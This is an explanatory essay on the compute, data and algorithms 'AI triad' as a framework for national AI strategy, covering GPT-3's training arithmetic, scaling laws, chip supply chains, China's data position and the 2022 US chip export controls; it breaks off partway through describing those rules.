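# The AI triad of compute, data and algorithms as a framework for national AI strategy

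## What is the AI triad, and where does it come from?

The AI triad is the division of machine learning's inputs into computing power (usually shortened to compute), data and algorithms. Ben Buchanan gave the division that name in his 2020 report *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which he wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He wrote it for policymakers rather than engineers, and it opens by summarising the technology in 13 words: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

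Machine learning displaced an older kind of AI, the expert system, in which programmers wrote human knowledge down as formal rules for a computer to apply. Beau Cronin (2016), in *The dynamic forces shaping AI*, recalls developers interviewing experts in person and turning the answers into decision rules, or writing detailed grammars so that a program could parse sentences. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on what grandmasters had told its developers. In machine learning, developers instead choose a learning procedure and supply examples, and the system learns its own rules from them, if "rules" is even the right word.

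Strictly, the triad describes only deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and underlies today's chatbots and coding agents. This focus slightly biases the framework toward compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of compute policy, has the same focus and acknowledges that deep learning needs far more compute than some other AI techniques, so anyone who looks only at deep learning is likely to conclude that compute matters a great deal.

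### The three inputs, and what happens to them

A neural network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a large network has billions of them. A model is a network after training has set its parameters to values that make it good at something.

Data is what a model learns from, including text, images, records, worked examples, and practice tasks that a computer can mark, such as games or programming exercises. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

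Algorithms are the methods by which developers build, train and run a model. They include the architecture (how the layers of the network connect) and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Buchanan at one point uses the word more broadly, describing the language model GPT-3 as an algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters. Most researchers would call GPT-3 a model and keep "algorithm" for the recipe that produced it. The narrower usage is better for policy, because protecting a recipe that fits in a published paper is different from protecting a finished model, which is a very large file.

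Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and by extension the chips that supply it. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job and is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip.

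Training combines the inputs. The network's parameters start out random. The computer runs a passage of text through the network, which produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. The computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with more text. None of these steps explicitly includes grammar or facts, but a model has to learn a good deal of both to predict text well.

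Once training ends, the parameters stop changing and the finished model can be run to do work, which is called inference. The network takes a user's text and computes probabilities for the next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but a developer trains each model roughly once and runs inference every time anybody uses it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* therefore attributes most AI compute to inference. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products, so the research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counts research, training and inference as separate uses.

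### GPT-3 in numbers

Buchanan illustrates the triad with GPT-3. The model is small and old by present standards, but its developer, OpenAI, published enough about it for outsiders to redo the calculations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text.

To get from there to compute, count the operations. Running one token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find the adjustments takes about twice as much, another 4. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens:

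6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues get 3.14 × 10²³ by the same method. The rule leaves out the "attention" operation, by which the model relates each token to earlier ones, but they estimate that this is less than a tenth of the total for models of this kind.

A FLOP count with 23 zeros is easier to grasp when converted into chips and days. The A100, a data-centre GPU from the chipmaker Nvidia, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). No large cluster sustains its peak, since chips sit idle while data moves between them. If the chips average 40% of peak, each does about 125 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.08 × 10¹⁹ a day, and the job takes about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days for a thousand A100s, or 80 years for one.

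The Megatron-LM paper estimated that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s, which is mostly consistent with the estimate here. Its chips ran at 45% of peak, faster than assumed here, but its software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. This adds a second forward pass and raises the 6 in the rule to 8. Three years later, *MegaScale* (2024) described a system that trained a model of the same size in 1.75 days on 12,288 GPUs, at 55% of peak. Training time for a model of a given size therefore depends on how many chips a developer can get and keep busy.

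For data, OpenAI's team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of it was poor, so they trained a small program to tell curated writing from raw web text and used its scores to choose what to keep. After they removed near-duplicates, 570 gigabytes remained, or about 410 billion tokens. They then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and a set of pages gathered by following links. During training, they sampled the sources they judged to be better more often, accepting some risk of rote memorisation in exchange for higher quality. Wikipedia made up well under 1% of the available tokens but 3% of what the model saw. The model went through it 3.4 times on average, while more than half of the filtered web text went unused.

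The algorithm's contribution to GPT-3 is harder to judge. Buchanan writes that the engineers devised a clever algorithm, but Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a fairly straightforward scaling up. They used the same architecture as GPT-2, their previous model, apart from a change in the pattern of attention. That architecture was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The algorithm was indispensable, but most of it was not new, so the size of the training run is the first place to look for why GPT-3 arrived in 2020 and not in 2018.

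Inference on GPT-3 requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 350 billion FLOP per token. Training used about as much compute as inference on 900 billion tokens. A service with a hundred million users would reach that total at 9,000 tokens per user.

### Why compute became the input to watch

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger version of an existing design would work. Earlier in 2020, for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had trained language models with between fewer than a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, a score that falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The loss followed power laws, smooth curves in which multiplying an input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling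 the parameters cut it by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Changing the network's proportions, for instance by making it deeper and narrower, hardly affected the loss. Measured relationships like these, between a model's performance and its size, data and training compute, are called scaling laws.

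This was remarkable for anyone trying to forecast AI, because a single number, compute, predicted the result of a training run before anyone had paid for it. Compute combines model size and data, as the 6 × parameters × tokens rule shows. The same curves explain why training is expensive, since each further 11% improvement costs ten times as much as the last. But compute is not sufficient by itself, as Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns whenever either model size or data was held fixed while the other grew.

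Researchers had wrongly advised spending most of any increase in compute on larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test with more than 400 models, which showed that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, was then trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and by that rule its compute would have been better spent on a smaller model of about 51 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Developers now often go well past 20, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small model trained for a very long time is cheap to run afterwards.

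Two cautions apply to forecasts based on scaling laws. First, the laws began as curves fitted to experiments, with no theory to explain them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the first theory that predicts the steepness of the curves from properties of language itself, but it covers only the case where data is the limiting factor. Second, and more important for a government, compute is a better guide to how well a model predicts text, which is measured by its loss, than to what the model can do. Loss changes smoothly with scale, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that on individual tasks some abilities improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse.

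### The division before Buchanan

Computer scientists had long used the three-part division, as Buchanan acknowledged, and several people had described it for wider audiences. The input they worried about changed over the years.

In July 2016 Cronin listed four ingredients, adding talent to compute, data and algorithms, and ranked them by scarcity. Algorithms were the least scarce because they were free online. Compute was "fully commoditized": a machine that rented for about a dollar an hour would have ranked near the top of the world's supercomputers in the early 1990s. Skilled people were hard to find, and large datasets were hardest of all, since only companies on the scale of Google or Facebook could collect them. Cronin did not expect this ranking to last. He said that new chip designs, among other things, might change it by raising the capital needed for the best methods until compute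 was no longer a cheap commodity, which is close to what happened.

Two years later OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It named three factors behind the advance of AI: algorithmic innovation, data and training compute. It then set the first two aside because they are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". For well-known systems, the analysts either counted operations from the published design or multiplied the number of chips by the days of training and an assumed rate of use, which is the reverse of the method applied to GPT-3 above. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, training compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

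A larger sample showed slower growth than OpenAI's analysts had found. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Compute for the very largest models doubled more slowly, about every ten months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

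Compute is easy to measure, but that does not make it the most important input, as OpenAI's analysts partly recognized. Their own appendix lists important results that took very little compute, including the original transformer paper, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). GPT-3, which was built on the transformer design, took about 3,640, or roughly 40,000 times as much. A chart of training compute would barely register the transformer, even though it made the later, larger training runs worthwhile.

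The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the case that compute is the deeper cause of progress in AI, and not merely the more visible one. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by adding what they know about chess or phonetics. This works for a while, but the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. Over slightly more than the life of a research project, methods that can use the extra computation overtake those built on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because the overtaken methods usually come from people who understood the subject. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

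Sutton uses Deep Blue as one of his cases, and he reads it in nearly the opposite way to Buchanan. Buchanan describes a machine stocked with grandmasters' knowledge, while Sutton describes a victory for massive search on special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Both can be right about the facts, since the program used expert advice and also searched enormously. But this makes it an awkward example of an expert system, and the hand-written grammars that Cronin describes would have illustrated Buchanan's contrast better. Sutton's essay is about which algorithms to pursue, though it is easy to misread as showing that algorithms hardly matter. Search and learning are themselves algorithms, and somebody had to find versions of them that keep improving as computation grows. Sutton barely discusses data.

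All of these writers were mainly explaining why AI had improved and what might improve it further. They said little about policy, though OpenAI's analysts suggested more public funding for academic research because experiments were becoming too expensive for universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) told members of Congress that interest in AI had surged around 2010 because big data, better machine learning and more processing power had converged. A June 2018 text from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, went further and tied national power to data, computing resources and human capital, comparing them to coal and oil.

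Buchanan used the three-part division as a guide for policymakers. The 2020 report first explains algorithms, data and computing power, then discusses what each means for policy. Buchanan warns that policymakers would otherwise be a passive audience for technologists and miss both what AI can do and where it fails. In a companion essay for Foreign Affairs, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he says more bluntly that officials had overlooked compute. Policy debate focused on algorithms and data, which was often compared to oil, and China did well in both. Compute was seen as a boring commodity, much as it had been in Cronin's ranking four years earlier, but Buchanan called it "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

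That last phrase assumes something that the explanatory work did not show. Kaplan's curves and OpenAI's chart are evidence that more compute goes with better models, but they don't show whether a government can add to its own supply of an input or cut off someone else's. The three inputs differ far more in this respect than they do inside a training run.

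## What can a government do with each input, and which can it deny to a rival?

In his 2020 report for CSET, Buchanan matched each input with different policies that a government can use to increase, direct or restrict it. He wrote that better algorithms come from skilled people, so governments can influence them through visas, education and research funding. They can influence data through rules about who may collect and share it and what privacy law puts off limits. They can influence compute through the supply of chips and controls on their export.

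How officials rank the inputs therefore shapes how they rank policies. An official who believes that algorithms drive progress should push for student visas and university grants. One who believes that data drives it will look hard at privacy law, and may come to see weaker privacy law in other countries as an advantage. One who believes that compute drives it will focus on chip manufacturing.

Buchanan writes that nations compete in all three inputs and that which one matters most is an academic question. That seems to avoid a choice governments have to make, because none has the money or attention to pursue all three equally. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his Foreign Affairs essay of the same year, subtitled "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". An editor may have written the subtitle, but the essay also favors computing power over data.

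The two positions are easier to reconcile if importance and control are separate questions, since Buchanan could then be agnostic about which input matters most and still hold firm views about which to control. An input can be the right one to withhold even if it doesn't contribute most to progress, as long as it is necessary, hard to replace with more of something else, and possible to keep from a rival.

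### Building up and denying

A government can build up an input at home or deny it to others, and a policy that serves one aim may do nothing for the other. *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the US government's existing legal powers by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists policy tools in order of how likely Washington is to use them on AI for national security. Federal research spending comes first, followed by restrictions on foreign investment, export controls and the vetting of visa applicants. Research spending builds up inputs at home, while the other tools mostly deny them to others. Visa policy can do either. Buchanan wants to issue visas to attract talented people, while vetting is meant to turn some of those people away.

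The aims can also conflict. A government that pays for open research strengthens its own universities but also gives the results to everyone else. Selling chips abroad funds a company's next design but also equips its customers, who may be rivals. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects to chip restrictions partly because refusing to sell gives up the leverage Washington has when the world depends on American technology.

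For compute, Buchanan's essay recommends that the United States keep chips or chipmaking machines from China while spending more on research and making computing time affordable for academics, few of whom could have paid to train GPT-3. Building computing capacity is slow even for rich countries that are free to buy the chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the AI developer Anthropic.

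China has gone furthest in using state policy to build up data. DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* traces the effort to 2015, when officials announced incentives to treat data as a factor of production, like land or labour. China later became the first country to create official data markets, and it lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. The University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) describes a National Data Bureau that oversees both data rules and data trading. yjernite's *China's AI Policies*, a survey of Chinese rules up to May 2026, identifies wider access to data, at home and across borders, as a central tool of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

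American proposals are more modest and rely on diplomacy. *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes that US trade officials press friendly governments to license important data to American developers for training, and that new trade agreements include data sharing. None of these Chinese or American measures deprives anyone else of data.

### Four tests for denial

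*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of compute policy, names four properties that make an input governable. The study covers safety regulation as well as rivalry between states, but the properties work well as tests of what a government can deny to a rival.

Detectability is whether outsiders can see who has the input and who is using it. Large-scale AI computing is hard to hide because of its size and power use. The study gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At eight chips per machine, the cluster has 2,500 machines drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, for a total of about 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. The building also needs permits and a very large grid connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a known data centre does not show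 what its computers are calculating.

An input is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Compute is excludable because anyone who wants to run a calculation must either possess chips or rent time on them from a company that does, and that company can refuse the customer or cut off access. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can have the same computing time. Renting makes denial harder, because a government that controls only the sale of hardware does not stop a rival from renting the same hardware in a third country.

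An input is quantifiable if officials can measure it, and so can set a limit and tell when somebody has crossed it. They can count chips and look up the speed, memory and connections of each chip model. The last property is concentration, meaning how few suppliers control some necessary step in production.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates the inputs, and the trained model that results from them, as follows.

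| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The study's ratings are judgments, and several are debatable. The data row, in particular, covers everything from public web pages to classified radar recordings. Data rates above algorithms on excludability, presumably because a hospital or an online platform can keep its records private for years, whereas methods tend to spread through papers and job changes. The study also rates talent, a secondary input, no higher than medium on any measure.

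A government can deny an input to a rival only if the input is excludable. If nobody can withhold it, it can't be denied, however easy it is to detect and measure. Detection and measurement help a government see whether its denial is working. Concentration determines how many companies and countries have to cooperate, and how long the rival will need to find or build another source. Compute appears strong on all four properties, but how much its concentration helps a government depends on who the suppliers are.

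### The chip supply chain

The United States has its most direct control over AI chips at the design stage. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when the 2024 study appeared, and American companies also dominate the software used to design chips, as Buchanan noted in Foreign Affairs. But design is mostly know-how, and China has its own designers, including Huawei. They find getting a good chip made in quantity harder than designing one.

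Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a factory that manufactures for other companies. The largest foundry company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, which uses the same market research.

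Those shares include old and simple chips, so they understate the concentration that matters for AI. For manufacturing processes of 10 nanometres and below (smaller is more advanced), the 2024 study puts TSMC at about 90% of the foundry market in 2020 and Samsung at the other 10%. SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in a single quarter of 2026, but 蘇 attributes the growth to chips for personal computers, supporting and networking chips for servers, and flash memory, and does not list the main AI processors as a source.

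TSMC depends in turn on the companies that make its lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw very fine lines. The 2024 study names only one manufacturer of EUV machines, ASML in the Netherlands, and says that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think that a factory could produce high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently. Older machines would still leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers, since Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment in 2020. Buchanan thought that withholding the equipment was more promising than withholding the chips, because China was less likely to succeed in building the equipment alone.

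Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips come packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that their processors spend less time waiting for data. Three companies compete to supply this memory: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race as custom chip demand*). Demand from AI has also caused memory shortages in other industries, according to *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026). SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

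While a long shortage lasts, it helps the country that is denying an input to a rival. The rival cannot easily turn to another seller, because other customers are already waiting to buy from them. The original seller also loses little, because someone else will buy what the rival would have bought. Both effects would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) points out that several layers of AI production are near-monopolies or duopolies with no substitute available soon. The market for oil, the usual comparison for data, is quite different, because a country that loses one oil supplier can generally find another.

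TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch and two of the three memory makers are Korean, so Washington can deny advanced chips to a rival only with the cooperation of other governments and companies, which have their own interests. After TSMC reported record earnings in October 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) described the company as increasingly explicit about the bargaining power its lead gives it. China holds a chokepoint too. Computing hardware and data-centre cooling both need heavy rare earths, and China processed 99% of the world's supply in 2023, according to *The Weakest Link*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

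Denial also works only on future supply, because export rules can't be used to recover chips a rival already has, and those chips keep working for years. Cutting off compute therefore mainly slows the growth of a rival's computing capacity. It has the most effect when each year's new chips far outnumber or outperform the existing ones.

### Why files and methods are hard to withhold

Data, algorithms and models are information, and copying them costs almost nothing. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the filtered web text used to train it came to 570 gigabytes. Both would fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. Repeating the training would still require a thousand A100 chips for a month.

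The 2024 study calls this the copy problem. An owner can keep data or a method private, but once it is public, removing the original from a website doesn't remove the copies. Societies normally restrain copying with intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties. These tools are imperfect at home and much weaker across borders, and a rival state is the least likely party to respect them. They may even put law-abiding people at a disadvantage, since they stop using something that everyone else keeps using. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

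Secrecy before publication is more promising. The 2024 study predicts that leading developers will disclose less about their algorithms, and contrasts OpenAI's open GPT-2 paper with its more guarded GPT-4 report. A secret method is valuable as long as it stays secret, but the company that holds it has to protect it from hackers and departing employees, and the government has few ways to help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of algorithmic secrets, and government's role in it, among the open research questions.

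Finished models are harder to deny to a rival than chips but easier than papers. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers and sells only the answers can turn customers away, as OpenAI has done with users in China. But according to the Fortune piece, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases models that anyone can download and run. One company's refusal matters much less when another gives away a model that is nearly as good. For the same reason, the high concentration of model-makers in the table is a weaker advantage than it looks, since any one of them could publish its model.

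The Substack writer guywj, in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, argues that an owner can withhold data effectively only if the data is a flow that loses value with age, so that users must keep coming back, and a single institution controls access to it. A fixed collection fails the first condition because once a developer has trained a model on it, the knowledge is in the model's parameters and the owner can no longer gain leverage by withholding the data. Sensor readings from factories fail the second because thousands of separate firms hold them.

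Ukraine's defence ministry lets American AI partners train on millions of combat videos from drones without taking copies away, and it can change the terms whenever it likes. Partners need continued access because electronic warfare changes so quickly that a model trained on footage from 2023 is noticeably less useful in the conditions of 2025. Britain's National Health Service data also has one legal custodian and grows every day, but guywj thinks a developer could extract so much from one bulk training run that losing later updates might not matter for years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive behind DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, is very valuable, but no country can withhold it. Scientists around the world contributed to it because it was open.

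This case for data as a chokepoint is sound, but it covers only specialised data that somebody can meter out, ideally by letting a model query a live database instead of learning from a copy. It does not cover the bulk text used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, which guywj calls the worst stage at which to bargain. A rival cut off from Ukrainian drone videos would have worse drone software but could still train a chatbot.

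### Does China have a data advantage?

If a government can't easily deny data to a rival, it still needs to know which country has more and whether that matters. The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee put the popular view in his book *AI Superpowers*: "where data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia." Buchanan thought that people had exaggerated the strategic value of data. He agreed that China had plenty, writing in Foreign Affairs that its bureaucracy collects massive amounts, but he questioned what it could do with them.

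*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET study of data and military AI, starts from the fact that a learning system needs data that suits its task and that somebody has digitised, cleaned and labelled. The country that first has such data for an application gains an advantage in it, however much raw data the country holds overall. Commercial records transfer badly to military tasks. Records of a billion mobile payments, for example, will not help a navy find a submarine. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, similarly said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A 2019 report from the think tank MacroPolo, covered in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, split the value of data into five elements. It found that China led on some and the United States on others, such as diversity.

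ARI reaches a different conclusion because it considers mostly different data. Writing in 2025, it focuses on the general-purpose models that now dominate AI and divides their data needs by stage of training. Pre-training takes trillions of raw tokens. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, takes millions of carefully chosen examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, takes millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments.

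ARI then finds several Chinese advantages. Chinese companies have faced about five copyright lawsuits over training data, compared with at least 47 for American companies, and the Communist Party's interests can override statute in Chinese courts. Chinese firms can reach most American websites, while many Chinese websites block foreign addresses or require a Chinese phone number tied to an official identity. Chinese firms also collect data more aggressively and face lighter penalties when caught. Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen, covertly compiled dossiers on more than two million people around the world and met no publicly reported legal penalty. China has over a billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States, and more than 700 million surveillance cameras. Beijing also requires approval before many kinds of dataset leave the country, which is about as close as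 any government has come to a general policy of denying data.

These points apply to different kinds of model. Camera footage and personal dossiers help with recognising and tracking people, but would do little for a model that writes software. Copyright and restricted access are real disadvantages for pre-training on text, but lawsuits make training more expensive and uncertain without removing the text, and the pages behind Chinese logins probably matter most for how well a model handles Chinese. Copyright is the disadvantage Washington could most easily remove, since it comes from American law.

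By ARI's own account, the United States has the advantage in data for the later stages of training. American platforms gather data from nearly every country, and agreements with Europe, Britain and others let American firms draw on valuable corporate records, including code repositories, financial transactions and company communications. ARI says such data underpins fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to rebuilding.tech, leading developers have already taken most or all of the public web and are looking for high-quality private data. If that is right, private data is now the scarce kind, and China's edge is clearest in data that every serious developer already has in bulk.

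Hwang (2020) argues in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* that authoritarian governments can get data more easily when they want it, an advantage that does not depend on how much data they have in total. I find this the hardest argument for a Chinese advantage to dismiss. In face recognition, for example, the Chinese company SenseTime worked with the government on surveillance and got both a large supply of face images and the chance to test its systems at scale without public consent. American developers faced criticism from researchers, investigations by journalists and bans by cities. Hwang expected Chinese companies to keep their lead in face recognition for the foreseeable future. This is consistent with Buchanan's scepticism, since that lead need not carry over to other uses of AI.

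### Hwang's terrain strategy

Most proposals for democracies facing this problem involve getting more data, which may mean weakening privacy. Hwang instead proposes changing the technology so that data matters less. He calls this a terrain strategy, in which a government funds research that would move the field towards the strengths of democracies. Governments could do this through existing institutions, since they have long funded science that companies neglect. Google and Facebook already own huge datasets, so they have little reason to develop methods that need less data.

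Two of his three research priorities concern the use of AI more than its inputs. Work on interpretability, fairness and privacy would produce systems that a democratic public might accept. Work on defeating surveillance would make AI less valuable to governments that want it for social control, although the same techniques would presumably work against cameras in democracies too.

The remaining priority is to reduce dependence on data, and Hwang names three ways. Few-shot learning aims to train a system on far fewer examples of a task. Simulation replaces real experience with virtual experience, so developers can train a robot arm to grasp objects without building and maintaining a room full of arms. In self-play, a system generates its own data by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned initially from 30 million moves in human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero used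 no human games.

Researchers would publish most of this work, so China could use it too. This matters less because Hwang isn't trying to deny anything to anyone. A method that saves data is worth most to whoever is short of it, so a government that lacks data can gain from research even if it shares the results.

How much a government with less data than its rival gains from better algorithms depends on the method. If the rival has twice as much data and performance follows a power law like those of Kaplan and colleagues, a technique that makes each example as useful as ten helps both sides equally, and the rival stays the same percentage ahead. To reach parity, the government needs a technique that makes the extra data nearly worthless, as AlphaZero did with human games, or a task on which both sides can become good enough that the difference doesn't matter.

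Hwang expects only what he calls narrow parity. Simulation works where people understand the rules well enough to program them, such as the rules for how objects move through space. It works much less well for emotions or the behaviour of crowds. Even in physical tasks, a drone trained in a simulation without wind may fly badly in real wind.

Within weeks of Hwang's paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model capable of few-shot learning. It could pick up many tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, but only after training on a vast amount of general text. It therefore needed less data for each task but much more data overall.

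It also needed a very large amount of compute, which fits a pattern Hwang had noticed. Simulation and self-play reduce the need to collect data by running enormous numbers of virtual trials, which require many chips. He therefore adds a condition to the strategy, which is that democracies that want to get by with less data must secure plentiful, affordable computing power for their universities and companies.

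## How far did the triad shape Washington's choice to restrict chips?

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about compute. In October 2022, the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. By then, Buchanan and others who had come from CSET were working in the White House.

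Buchanan's longer CSET report, also from 2020, gives reason to doubt that the triad caused Washington's chip restrictions. In it, he warned that export controls on chips might help for some years but would probably be a net negative in the long run.

The usual argument for such a warning is that a chip ban would hand Nvidia's Chinese competitors a market. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises a version that critics made in September 2022, after part of the new policy became public. The critics argued that Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not catch up without customers. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. CSIS accepts this reasoning for a ban on chips alone. Buchanan preferred to withhold chipmaking equipment, so his 2020 report supports only part of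 what Washington did two years later.

### From a theory to a White House policy

ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, gives Buchanan's own account of what happened in between. He arrived at the White House in 2021 as part of a small group already convinced that compute was central to AI. The others he names are Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. They could not prove their case, and most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, heard them out and gave them "a lot of rope".

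The other agencies did not agree until late 2022. At one meeting, someone addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the government dealt in practice. Buchanan said in the interview that the theory wasn't that difficult and that many people had written about it in 2019 and 2020. His response makes the theory sound more settled than it was, given what his own report had said about the long-run effect of chip controls.

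By his account, he was a "maximalist" inside the government, and his main regret is that the controls did not come sooner and go further. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier, and in 2022 he would have used the better technical test for chips that Washington adopted a year later. He also describes a more aggressive option for chipmaking equipment, which was to ban sales to China worldwide under American law instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. Washington later adopted some version of all three measures.

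Buchanan has a stake in the policy. He helped make it, is proud of it, and discloses that he now advises AI companies including Anthropic, which supports strict controls. But evidence from the time also supports his claim that AI was the target. CSIS described the rules as an attack on China's AI industry in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT brought the technology to most of Washington's attention.

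Sullivan had set out the aim in a September 2022 speech, quoted in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, saying that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Until then Washington had tried to stay about two generations of chipmaking technology ahead of China. That approach allowed China to keep improving as long as the United States did too, but under Sullivan's aim any Chinese progress that narrows the gap is a loss.

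Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China strategy that draws on interviews with officials, identifies the same change. Besides keeping military technology from China, the government now wanted a large advantage in general-purpose technology, especially advanced computing, on the theory that the advantage would compound over time. The group around Buchanan had been arguing for this theory, which makes much more sense for AI than for a particular missile part.

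### What the October 2022 rules restricted

The rules of October 7, 2022 applied to four stages of the supply chain, the first of which was the finished chip. Sellers needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials told them to expect a refusal. Nvidia's A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, was just fast enough to be covered.

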